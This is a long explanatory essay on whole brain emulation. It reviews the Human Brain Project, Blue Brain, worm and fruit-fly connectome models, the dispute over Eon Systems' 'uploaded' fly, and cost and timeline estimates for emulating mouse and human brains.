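Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist at University College London who served on the Human Brain Project's mediation committee, told Science|Business that the project had adopted many of the suggestions on governance but few of the scientific ones (*€1B Human Brain Project back on track after Commission signs new contract*). In later years the project turned to atlases, shared data and models at several levels of detail, and it never simulated a human brain.

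### What the money bought

The Human Brain Project closed in September 2023 after spending €607 million, €406 million of it from the European Union. More than 500 researchers produced over 3,000 publications. They mapped about 200 brain regions in three dimensions, using tissue from several donors to account for differences between people, and identified six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex. They also built a scaffold of part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, with around five million neurons and 40 billion synapses. The maps and software are now on a shared platform called EBRAINS.

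Defenders of the project can also point to medicine. Viktor Jirsa of Aix-Marseille University and his colleagues build a model of an epilepsy patient's brain from scans and use it to estimate where seizures start, so that surgeons can decide what to remove. They began a trial in 2019 and recruited 356 patients in France, but had not yet reported results when the official reviewers finished writing in July 2024.

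Jirsa achieved the project's most promising medical result by giving up the cellular detail of Markram's approach. His software, The Virtual Brain, models the average activity of large populations of neurons and connects them using the patient's own scans. Surgeons need to know how a seizure travels between regions, and a coarse model of the patient's own brain is more useful for that than a detailed model of a generic one.

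The official review, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), is very favourable. It calls the simulation work probably one of the most successful parts of the project and credits it with starting a new kind of digital neuroscience. In EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, Katrin Amunts, the project's scientific director from 2016, welcomes the assessment as outside recognition. The five reviewers did not work for the project, but they had all helped the Commission monitor it during its ten years, so they were partly judging the results of their own monitoring. They also report that few people used the project's platform for sharing clinical data, and they accept that nobody yet fully understands the human brain.

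Scientists who spoke to the press as the project ended were more critical. Frégnac, who was still a member, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a physicist who left after signing the open letter, had expected a conceptual breakthrough within ten years and did not see one. Timothy O'Leary of the University of Cambridge thought the project had created lasting communities of researchers, but he doubted that it would have been funded without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, the promise helped the project win its grant but began to do harm almost immediately afterwards.

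In March 2023 the Commission turned down a request for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running. It then reopened the competition and granted the same amount from January 2024.

### How Blue Brain ended

Markram kept control of his Swiss project, Blue Brain, so it is a fairer test of his method than the European Human Brain Project. It also outlasted the European project, ending in December 2024 after nearly twenty years. He told The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* that the Swiss government had given him 330 million francs, and that about 1,100 scientists had produced more than 12 million lines of software. A new foundation, the Open Brain Institute, offers the software free.

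The Blue Brain Project's final goal was a model of the whole mouse brain. Its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* describes a reference model with detailed models for most parts and simpler ones for areas that researchers know less about. It adds that these are "not exact digital twins of a specific brain" but combine average information about the cells and their connections. The project's *Press Resources* list 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses. The neuron count is about the same as a mouse's and less than a thousandth of a person's.

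Fifteen years after his TED talk in Oxford, Markram had a method for assembling an average mouse brain. Calling this "mission accomplished" is reasonable if the mission was to develop the tools, but it is hard to reconcile with what he promised in the talk.

### Bigger simulations

Other groups have run much larger simulations, mostly by making the neurons simpler. In 2012 IBM simulated 530 billion neurons, about six times as many as in a human brain, and stated that this was not a biologically realistic brain. In 2013 a Japanese and German team simulated 1.7 billion neurons with random connections on Japan's K computer. In a 2020 paper, Hiroshi Yamaura, Jun Igarashi and Tadashi Yamazaki described using the same machine to simulate a cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement. Their model had as many neurons as a human cerebellum. When they gave it the input for a reflex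 that keeps the eyes on a moving scene, its neurons fired in patterns similar to those in animals.

In November 2025, Yamazaki's group at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo and Anton Arkhipov's at the Allen Institute produced the largest simulation with branching neurons, a model of a whole mouse cortex run on Fugaku, the K computer's successor. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) reports that the model has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 regions. According to Liarokapis's *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), one second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute.

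| Simulation | Neurons | Time to compute one second | What the team tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion, simple | 26 minutes | Size and speed |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.7 billion, simple | 40 minutes | Size and speed |
| Cerebellum, published 2020 | 68 billion, simple | 10 minutes | Neural activity in an eye reflex |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Almost 10 million, branching | 32 seconds | Activity at rest |

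The Fugaku model has about 300 times as many neurons as Markram's 2015 block. Its builders used Allen Institute databases of cell types and connections, which combine measurements from many mice. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the cortex in a resting state, so there was no behaviour to compare with a mouse's. In a news release quoted by GeekWire, Arkhipov called the result a technical milestone that made the team confident that much larger models were achievable. Yamazaki called it "only the first step", according to GEN.

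A much smaller model can produce behaviour if researchers design it for that purpose. In 2012 Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada built Spaun, a model with 2.5 million simple neurons that looked at digits and drew its answers with a simulated arm. It could copy a digit, remember a list and complete a simple pattern. The team decided what each part should compute, then worked out connections that would do it. This approach is closer to Kurzweil's functional model than to Markram's, though Spaun could perform only eight tasks.

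### Why more computing did not keep the promise

IBM's 2012 simulation ran more simple neurons than a person has, yet it came no closer to a mind than Markram's models did, so the number of neurons was not the main obstacle. Nobody knew how to connect them or what each one should do. Faster computers would have let Markram run his models sooner and on a larger scale, but he still would not have known which synapses a rat had formed or how those synapses change as it learns.

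Computing power did limit detailed models. Pipa and colleagues write that enough information exists to build large-scale models, but that running them at the level of cells takes more computing power than most researchers can get. The models they discuss need only general information about cell types and typical connections, while a model that reproduced what a brain can do would need much more. The Fugaku team used one of the world's most powerful computers to simulate a cortex at rest, which also suggests that hardware was not the only limit.

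The two projects mostly count against Kurzweil's brain-based route. As he expected, hardware improved enough to run larger simulations every few years, while knowledge of what to put in them improved much more slowly. He was right to doubt that molecular detail was the way to build an intelligent machine. But the projects did not produce the functional model he wanted either, so they don't support his claim that brain research would supply the software by 2029.

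The missed deadline does not show that whole brain emulation is impossible. The Human Brain Project dropped its original aim within a few years and received little more than half of the planned €1.19 billion, so nobody carried out the 2013 plan in full. More importantly, all of Markram's large models used statistical wiring, so their failure to produce a mind is weak evidence about what a copy of one real brain would do. Researchers have begun to answer that question with much smaller animals, whose wiring they can measure synapse by synapse.

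## What complete wiring diagrams of a worm and a fly allow

In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published the complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons. They traced the cells by hand through electron microscope pictures of thin slices. The diagram has roughly 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Nobody has yet built a working copy of the worm, which suggests that a brain simulation needs more than wiring.

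### Forty years with the worm

Volunteers started OpenWorm in 2011 to build that copy as free software. Its virtual body can swim and crawl when programmers supply the muscles with a suitable rhythm. The project also has models of the nervous system that use the connectome, but they do not generate the worm's behaviour from the wiring alone.

Newer models get further by adjusting quantities that the diagram does not contain. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues in Beijing simulated 136 of the worm's neurons in electrical detail. They tuned the connection strengths until the cells' activity rose and fell together much as it does in living worms, and their virtual worm zigzagged towards food like a real one. But more than one set of values can produce the right behaviour, as with the lobster's stomach circuit. Eduardo Izquierdo and Randall Beer found this in 2018 when they used a computer search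 to fill in the unknown values in a model of crawling.

The pictures from the 1980s show where two neurons meet, but not whether the first excites or inhibits the second. Knowing which chemical messenger the first neuron releases does not always reveal the effect. In 2007 Sreekanth Chalasani and colleagues studied a smell neuron that releases the messenger glutamate onto two other cells, exciting one and inhibiting the other because the two cells have different receptors.

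The strength of each connection is also uncertain. Two neurons with ten synapses between them probably influence each other more than two with one, but the count is only a rough guide. In most of the worm's neurons, voltage rises and falls smoothly rather than in all-or-nothing pulses, so a model needs the electrical properties of each cell, which are hard to measure in cells this small.

Neurons also communicate outside their synapses by releasing neuropeptides, small proteins that drift through the tissue and act on any cell with the right receptor. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recorded how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The wiring predicted the responses poorly, and some signals bypassed it.

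Finally, worms learn to avoid salt after going hungry in salty surroundings. Such learning can change the strength of existing connections without adding new ones, so the same diagram could describe the worm before and after it learns.

All this supports Allen and Greaves, who said that a scan records structure but not function. The missing information may still be obtainable. Researchers have since identified the neurotransmitters of nearly all the worm's neurons, for example, but they needed separate experiments to do so.

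### A fly brain with one adjustable number

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain. The connectome contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, according to the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант. Software traced the cells through electron microscope images, and people then corrected its mistakes. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault puts the correction work at 33 person-years in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026).

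Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a slightly earlier version of the map, with 127,400 neurons, into a working simulation. They used about the simplest rule that still resembles a neuron:

1. Every neuron rests at −52 millivolts.
2. When neuron j fires, each neuron i that it connects to receives an input 1.8 milliseconds later. The size of the input is 0.275 millivolts multiplied by the number of synapses from j to i. It is positive if j's predicted transmitter is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory.
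3. The input fades over a few milliseconds. Meanwhile the neuron's voltage moves in response and leaks back towards its resting level.
4. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires. It then returns to −52 and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

The third step follows two equations, in which v is the voltage, g is the total input still acting on the cell, and times are in milliseconds:

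dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ + 52)) / 20 and dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / 5

A resting neuron has to gain 7 millivolts before it fires. Solving the equations shows that one synapse acting once raises the voltage by at most 0.04 millivolts, because the input fades before the cell has fully responded. About 160 synapses would have to act at the same moment to make the neuron fire, but about 51 are enough if the incoming neurons fire 100 times a second.

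Every neuron in the model has the same threshold, leak and delay, whatever its shape or type. Most of these values come from earlier studies. Shiu's team fitted only the 0.275, choosing it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a particular motor neuron to about 80% of its maximum. A model of the fly's visual system published the same year has 734 adjustable numbers.

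### From sugar to the proboscis

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. Shiu's team made the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the model fire and followed the activity through the brain. Between 45 and 455 neurons responded, depending on the signal's strength, and MN9 was one of them.

MN9's response alone proves little, since the team had set the free number to produce it. They therefore tested the model with randomly shuffled connection weights. MN9 fired in every simulation with the real weights but in only one of 100 with shuffled ones, so its response depended on the fly's particular pattern of connections.

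The researchers also tested the model's predictions in living flies. They bred flies in which a chosen type of neuron fires in response to light, and watched whether the light made the proboscis extend. They did this for 106 types of neuron from the feeding area, without selecting the ones they expected to work.

| | Proboscis extended in living flies | Did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
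| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most neurons have no effect on the proboscis, so predicting no effect every time would have been correct for 92 types, or 87%. More impressively, 10 of the 11 types that the model predicted would extend the proboscis did so, although it missed four others.

The paper's headline figure is that 91% of 164 testable predictions agreed with experiments. Without the light-activation screen, accuracy was 84%. The predictions concern particular neurons, such as whether one responds to water or whether silencing it stops the fly from drinking, so these figures don't measure how closely a simulated fly behaves like a real one.

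Some of the model's successes were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to mildly salty food. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding but could not override a strong taste of sugar. When the researchers activated the neurons in living flies, fewer flies extended the proboscis to a weak sugar solution, but a strong solution still triggered the response.

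Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model also predicted that only the first group would activate this neuron strongly, which the wiring diagram alone would not suggest. Recordings from living flies showed the same result. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's signal, but the team had not yet tested that in flies.

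These results count against the strong view that a wiring diagram cannot reveal function. They also partly support Robin Hanson's claim that an emulation needs models of cells but no theory of thought, since the researchers gave the model no description of sugar or feeding. But both pathways are short reflexes, and the researchers chose them because decades of work had already identified the neurons at each end.

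### What the fly map leaves out

The model's failures match the gaps that worm researchers had found. Activating a neuron type called Usnea makes living flies extend the proboscis, but it did not do so in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides. They found that blocking a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides had the same effect on feeding as silencing Usnea.

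Another neuron type, Phantom, seems to work by inhibiting an inhibitor. The model cannot reproduce this because all its neurons are silent until something excites them, so there is no activity to suppress. Real neurons often fire without any outside stimulus.

Researchers still partly guess which connections excite and which inhibit. About a quarter of the fly's neurons use glutamate, which can do either, as in the worm. Shiu's team assumed it always inhibits. When they assumed it always excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false alarm rate in the screen rose from 1% to 16%.

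The map also comes from one fly on one day, and it contains no information about hunger, mating or recent experience, which all change how a fly responds to food. The model does not learn, so its response to sugar stays the same after repeated exposure.

Researchers can estimate some of the missing numbers by training the network on a task. In the visual model with 734 adjustable numbers, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues kept the measured connections fixed and trained the unknown quantities until the network could detect motion. According to Троицкий вариант, the activity of the model's neurons then agreed with about 25 independent studies not used in the training. Sebastian Seung, one of the leaders of FlyWire, told The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* that such papers were starting "an entirely new field". These papers suggest that a connectome greatly narrows the possibilities but does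 not determine the answer.

### The "uploaded" fly

Philip Shiu now leads engineering at Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate a mouse brain and eventually a human one. On 7 March 2026 its co-founder Alexander Wissner-Gross posted a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. The next day the chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote that Eon had "uploaded a fruit fly" and called it "a real uploaded animal". Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil's business partner, helped spread the news and described the fly as "a living being".

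Three days after the video, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the system worked. The virtual world stimulates sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. The software reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into commands for a simulated body. The body's movements then change what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats every 15 milliseconds.

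The connectome therefore supplied the steps between sensing and deciding. For example, virtual dust activated touch neurons in the antennae, and the activity spread through the mapped connections to neurons that trigger grooming. Two other neurons steered the simulated fly, a third set its walking speed, and activity in the neuron MN9 represented feeding. In a real fly, more than a thousand neurons carry signals from the brain to the rest of the body.

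The walking came from existing controllers that had learned to imitate real flies, which Eon used with NeuroMechFly, an existing model of a fly's body. The map covered only the brain, so it did not include the nerve cord that coordinates a fly's legs. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each output neuron would affect the body. They also connected Lappalainen's visual model but described its effect as "decorative", because it hardly influenced what the fly did.

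Controllers of this sort can produce lifelike movement without a connectome. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes another simulated fly, built by Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues, which has 67 body segments. The simulation also models the air around the fly's wings. The fly learned to fly by copying the paths of real flies, including their rapid turns.

For its report *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), The Verge asked outside scientists about Eon's claim. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal said that Eon's technical post had arrived late and still gave too little detail to check the claims. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, pointed out that the virtual fly does not fly and wanted Eon to compare its behaviour with data from real flies.

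Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said Eon was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain, because it had the connections but not their strengths or transmitters. This is a little unfair, since Shiu's model includes predicted transmitters and uses synapse counts as connection strengths. But both are estimates, and Nayebi was right that the movement system was not a copy of the fly's.

Bates and The Verge's reporter also could not tell what Andregg meant by "91% behavior accuracy". The number matches the share of correct predictions in Shiu's 2024 paper, which tested individual neurons in two reflexes and involved no virtual body. Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, which reprints Wissner-Gross's announcement, gives 95% instead. Троицкий вариант says this figure does not appear in the original paper, though it matches the 101 correct answers out of 106 in the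 screen. Neither figure measures how realistic the fly in the video was.

Andregg stood by his claim, telling The Verge that uploading comes in "different levels", that this was an early version with many limitations, and that Eon had never called it a perfect replica. He also said that he and his collaborators thought the fly was "conscious in a limited sense". Eon gives no support for this in its technical post, where it warns readers not to treat the demonstration as proof that structure alone can reproduce a fly's full behaviour.

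Shiu was more cautious than his chief executive. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he said that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Eon's critics would probably have objected much less to that description. Even Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, complained of "science by press release" in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*.

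Eon had not published a peer-reviewed paper on the virtual fly by mid-October 2026, according to Троицкий вариант. Eon did get several published models to run together in a loop. But Shiu had already shown the grooming and feeding responses in a model without a body, so the video added little evidence that the brain model was right.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues at the University of Washington showed in *The digital sphinx* (2026) that a realistic walk proves little. They connected the 302-neuron network of *C. elegans* to a simulated fly body, randomly linking the body's 148 position sensors to the worm's sensory neurons. They then trained an artificial neural network to convert the worm's motor neuron activity into forces at the fly's leg joints, rewarding it for matching the movements of real flies.

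The resulting creature walked very much like a fly. This result is biologically absurd, because worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total. The trained network had done all the learning. Brunton and colleagues say a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's, which only had to produce activity rich enough for the trained network to use.

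Unlike the sphinx, Eon's fly used walking controllers that already worked, and its model brain only steered them and switched between behaviours. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, the method also used to train the sphinx, whereas Eon's own post describes controllers trained by imitation. The natural-looking walk of both the sphinx and Eon's fly came from software that had learned from real flies, so it is not evidence about the connectome.

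Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested a better test, which is to replace the real connectome with a random one and see whether the behaviour persists. Shiu's team had done something similar for the sugar reflex in 2024, and the reflex disappeared. Running the same comparison on the complete virtual fly would show whether the wiring affects anything visible in the video. Another test is to look for known patterns of activity in the simulated brain. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks whether Eon's model reproduced the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a spot of activity moves round as the animal turns.

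### The male fly and its video games

A new map soon filled the largest gap in Eon's wiring. The Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, Google and two research groups in Cambridge mapped the central nervous system of an adult male fly, including the nerve cord. The map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). The team released the finished data in June 2026, and *Cell* published the paper on 3 September.

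Researchers can use this map to follow a signal from the eye through the brain to the neurons that drive the muscles. Another team's map of a fly's brain and nerve cord appeared in *Nature* in June. That map suggests that local circuits control much of the fly's movement, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. If so, a model that reads a few commands from the brain and passes them to ordinary software leaves out an important part of how a fly behaves.

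The male map is free to download, and within days people had connected it to video games. *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet* (Ferreira, 2026) lists projects that had it play *Minecraft*, park a car, trade bitcoin and cut a doner kebab. Gizmodo's *Google mapped a fruit fly's brain* (2026) describes a version of the shooting game *Doom* in which each frame stimulates the model's sensory neurons. The developer assigned the model's neural activity to the game's controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, which the developer hopes will make the model learn. Another developer's simulated fly jumped and repeatedly walked into walls in *Super Mario 64*.

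Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and concluded that most of those he could examine did not show a complete loop from sensation to movement. One played the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, but its developer said it had been overtrained on a single song and could not play others, so it was hardly using its visual input. Other developers had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or altered the connections themselves during training. In such cases, Mineault writes, "the connectome is beside the point". He enjoyed the projects and thought some might lead to real science, but he was clear that nobody had uploaded a fly.

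Researchers have begun to compare the fly's wiring with altered versions, a test that the video games lacked. Popular AI reports on an October 2026 preprint that used the male fly's wiring as the design for an artificial network. The network did better on two tasks than versions with scrambled connections, in which each neuron kept the same number of connections. A different study found no consistent advantage on a task that turns data into short codes. Both studies test whether fly wiring is useful for computing, and a good score would not mean that the network works like a fly.

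Other researchers are trying to get behaviour from the wiring with less training. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) uses a map that includes the nerve cord. *The cyborg fly* (2026), a preprint by a single author, finds that reflexes still work when engineered actuators move the body, but coordination requires substitutes for parts of the fly's own control system. If other groups confirm this, even the larger map will work best on short paths from a sense organ to a muscle, as Shiu's model did.

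## What emulating a mouse or human brain would still require

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fruit fly, and a person has about 86 billion. Models built on the fly's complete wiring diagram still reproduce little beyond short reflexes. Two assessments by people who take brain emulation seriously describe what emulating the larger brains would require. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a roadmap drawn up after a workshop in Oxford. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* has five authors, including Philip Shiu, who built the fly model, and Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the Fugaku mouse cortex. Neither document is neutral; Shiu, for example, owns shares in Eon Systems.

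### How much detail, and how much computing

Sandberg and Bostrom sort brain models into eleven levels of detail. Level 4 treats each neuron as a simple unit that fires, as Shiu's fly model does. Level 5 adds branches, ion channels and voltages, as Markram's models did, and level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals inside the cell. Level 11 would follow quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6.

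Their answer assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, where details below some level don't matter to the behaviour of the whole. Turbulent fluids lack this property, but digital computers have it, so software can imitate an old games console by tracking its bits and ignoring its electrons. Nobody knows whether the brain has it, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation might be infeasible if it doesn't.

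"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" estimates the computing an emulation would need by multiplying the number of parts by the work each part requires. At level 5, a human brain has about 10¹⁵ compartments. If each takes a thousand calculations per step, and the model runs 10,000 steps a second, the total is 10²² calculations a second. The paper then estimates when $1 million would buy that much computing, using a slower trend based on ordinary computers and a faster one based on supercomputers.

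| Level of detail | Calculations per second | Slow trend | Fast trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: simple firing neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5: branches and ion channels | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6: chemistry inside cells | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |

A project with a $1 billion budget could bring the slow dates forward by 19 years and the fast ones by 11. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulation of simpler mammals one or two decades earlier.

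The first row can now be checked. For $1 billion, the slow trend gives 2023 and the fast trend gives 2008. Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost about $600 million, passed 10¹⁸ calculations a second in 2022. The fastest machine of 2008 was about a thousand times slower. The slow trend was therefore almost exactly right, and the fast one was about fourteen years too early.

These dates concern only hardware. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and money for scanning facilities were most likely to hold emulation back. Since then, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai has run a model with 86 billion simple neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. It ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. The computer was large enough for a crude human-sized model, but the researchers had nothing like a human wiring diagram to run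 on it. They estimated the connections from brain scans that cannot show individual cells, then adjusted the model's settings until its simulated scans resembled real ones.

Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, estimates that simulating a mouse brain with simple model neurons would take about 20 current graphics processors, and a human brain about 20,000. These estimates are rough. For a mouse, the full report gives 10¹⁴ calculations a second, while its web summary in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives 50 to 100 times as many. Existing machines are easily fast enough for either figure. A human-sized model would be harder to run at full speed, mainly because the processors spend most of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

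In the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons thinks the central problem is getting the data to set each neuron's properties correctly. Hardware cannot explain why small brains have not been emulated, since, by his account, one chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, enough for six worms.

### Recording a living brain

According to the 2025 report, emulation requires recording what neurons do in a living brain, mapping how they connect, and building a model from both kinds of data. Sandberg and Bostrom instead proposed scanning a dead brain, interpreting the scan and running the result. They knew that a scan might not reveal what each part does and called for research on the problem, but did not make recording from living brains one of their main requirements.

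Recordings of neural activity show how strongly and quickly neurons respond, which a wiring diagram does not, and modellers can check the finished model against them. Ideally researchers would capture every spike, the brief electrical pulse a neuron sends when it fires, from at least 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Nobody has done this for any species. The best recordings cover about half of a worm's neurons and perhaps 80% of those in a larval zebrafish, which has about 100,000. Most last minutes or hours and sample too slowly to catch individual spikes.

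The method that follows a million neurons in a mouse's cortex takes only two readings a second. Schons suggests a target of 200 readings a second from all 70 million neurons, which would produce 7,000 times as much data. Better cameras alone will not be enough, because brain tissue scatters light and microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Electrodes reach deeper but damage tissue and sample few cells. During operations on people, surgeons have used a modern probe to record about 100 neurons at once for 10 to 20 minutes. According to the 2025 report, complete recordings of a human brain will probably never be possible.

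Even a complete recording might not be enough, since different settings can produce the same activity, as in the models of the lobster's stomach circuit. To learn how one neuron affects another, researchers need to switch the first on or off and watch the second. With a wiring diagram, they could skip nearly all of these experiments if unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other, because only about 0.01% of the possible pairs of neurons in a fly's brain are connected.

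For a mouse or a person, modellers would have to infer most of what neurons do from their structure and chemistry. The report proposes learning how to do this in small animals, where researchers can measure both. The most advanced attempt uses one larval zebrafish. A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia Research Campus recorded about 70,000 of its neurons for two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons expected the connectome in 2026 and says the project has cost over $10 million since 2019.

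Researchers have trained a neural network on the recordings to predict the fish's brain activity. Training it first on data from two other fish did not improve its predictions. This is only one early result, but emulating a mouse would depend on knowledge that carries over from one animal to another, and eventually from one species to another.

### What a cubic millimetre contains

The largest combined study of activity and wiring in a mammal comes from MICrONS, an American consortium that published its main results in 2025. Its researchers showed films to a mouse and recorded about 75,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex over 14 sessions. They then sliced and imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, which contained about 120,000 neurons. Software found 523 million synapses in the images.

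The team needed both kinds of data to find that neurons that respond to similar things connect to each other more often than expected from their positions. This sort of rule could help modellers infer function from structure, but it describes a tendency, so they couldn't use it to determine what a particular synapse does.

MICrONS researchers also trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice. It predicted how neurons would respond to films that were not in its training data, and the team could adapt it to a new mouse by retraining only its outer parts. The network did not use the brain's wiring, so it is a simulation rather than an emulation. It needed far less data than an emulation would, and for some purposes it may be more useful.

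The map was still unfinished in January 2025, when people had checked and corrected the axons (the long output fibres) of about 1,700 cells, or 1.4% of the neurons in the block. The block is about 1/450 of a mouse's brain. The American programme that followed aims for samples of 10 cubic millimetres, which would still be only 2% or 3% of the brain.

In 2024 researchers published a map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex that surgeons had removed from an epilepsy patient. The sample contained about 16,000 neurons, and people had fully checked 104 of them. Each check took an expert more than three and a half hours. At that rate, checking every neuron in one human brain would take about 150 million years of full-time work.

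### The price of a neuron

Most of the work of mapping a brain is proofreading, so the cost per neuron matters more than the number of neurons. The 2025 report estimates that the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are larger and have far more branches. Schons says that proofreading a neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes in a fly but can take 40 hours in a mouse, and that it currently costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents.

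In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, according to Schons. The imaging would take 20 electron microscopes five years, and the whole project could take 17 years. The proofreading estimate works out to $100–300 per neuron. Schons's own figure is $1,000 per neuron, which would raise the proofreading cost to $70 billion.

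Checking a neuron currently costs $1,000. A budget of $1 billion for a mouse brain allows about $14 for each of its 70 million neurons, so the cost would have to fall about 70-fold. A budget of $100 billion for a human brain allows about $1.16 for each of its 86 billion neurons, so the cost would have to fall about 860-fold, assuming that human neurons cost no more to check than mouse neurons.

In 2025 Google researchers released PATHFINDER, software that judges whether a traced fragment looks like part of a real neuron. Schons says it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the cost of proofreading would fall from $1,000 to $12.50 a neuron, or $875 million in total. Adding Wellcome's estimate for imaging brings the total to $1.1–1.2 billion.

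Schons is more optimistic. He first says that a mouse brain could take about five years and $100 million, though he later says "low hundreds of millions" for the first one. His estimate relies on two other techniques. Expansion microscopy soaks tissue in a polymer that swells, which makes synapses large enough to see with an ordinary light microscope. The non-profit E11 Bio combines this with protein "barcodes" that give neurons distinctive colours, making them easier to tell apart. In its demonstration, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate, but the piece of tissue was about a 45,000th the size of a mouse brain.

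The raw images of a human brain would take up one to three billion terabytes, though compression might greatly reduce that. Imaging the whole brain within ten years would require about 30,000 electron microscopes running at current speeds.

### A crude extrapolation

The history of connectomes tempts people to draw a curve. The worm's 302 neurons in 1986 and the fly's 139,255 in 2024 are a factor of 461 apart, or 8.8 doublings in 38 years. That is one doubling every 4.3 years. Getting from the fly to the mouse takes another nine doublings, and getting to a human brain takes 19.2:

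2024 + 19.2 × 4.3 ≈ 2107

The same curve puts emulation of a mouse brain at around 2063. These dates are no better than the optimists' forecasts, though a sceptic could present them as what the record shows. The calculation uses only two points, and an exponential curve can fit any two points perfectly, so the fit provides no evidence that growth is exponential. The calculation also leaves out the other points that could contradict the curve.

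The result changes greatly if one more data point is added. In 2023 researchers published the connectome of a fruit fly larva, which has 3,016 neurons. A forecast made that year from the worm and the larva would have given a doubling time of 11 years and a human connectome around 2299. A forecast based only on the larva and the adult fly would have given more than five doublings in a year and a human connectome in 2027. The size of the largest connectome jumps whenever a big project finishes, so the predicted date depends mostly on which projects the forecaster counts.

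The forecast date also depends on what the forecaster measures. The price per neuron fell from $16,500 to $100, halving about every five years. If that trend continued from $100, the price would reach $1.16 around 2057, half a century before the date from neuron counts. Starting from the $1,000 for mouse neurons moves the date to about 2074. All these forecasts assume that future progress will resemble the past, but an 80-fold reduction in proofreading would deliver about 33 years of that progress at once. If that reduction holds up on a whole brain, the 2107 date would be far too late for a map, though the problem of recording activity would remain.

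### When the experts expect it

Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval zebrafish's, in three to eight years for around $100 million. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse brain emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He acknowledges that costs could be ten times higher and that the mouse brain could take ten years longer. The human brain could take 20 to 50 years longer, which would extend his range to almost 2100.

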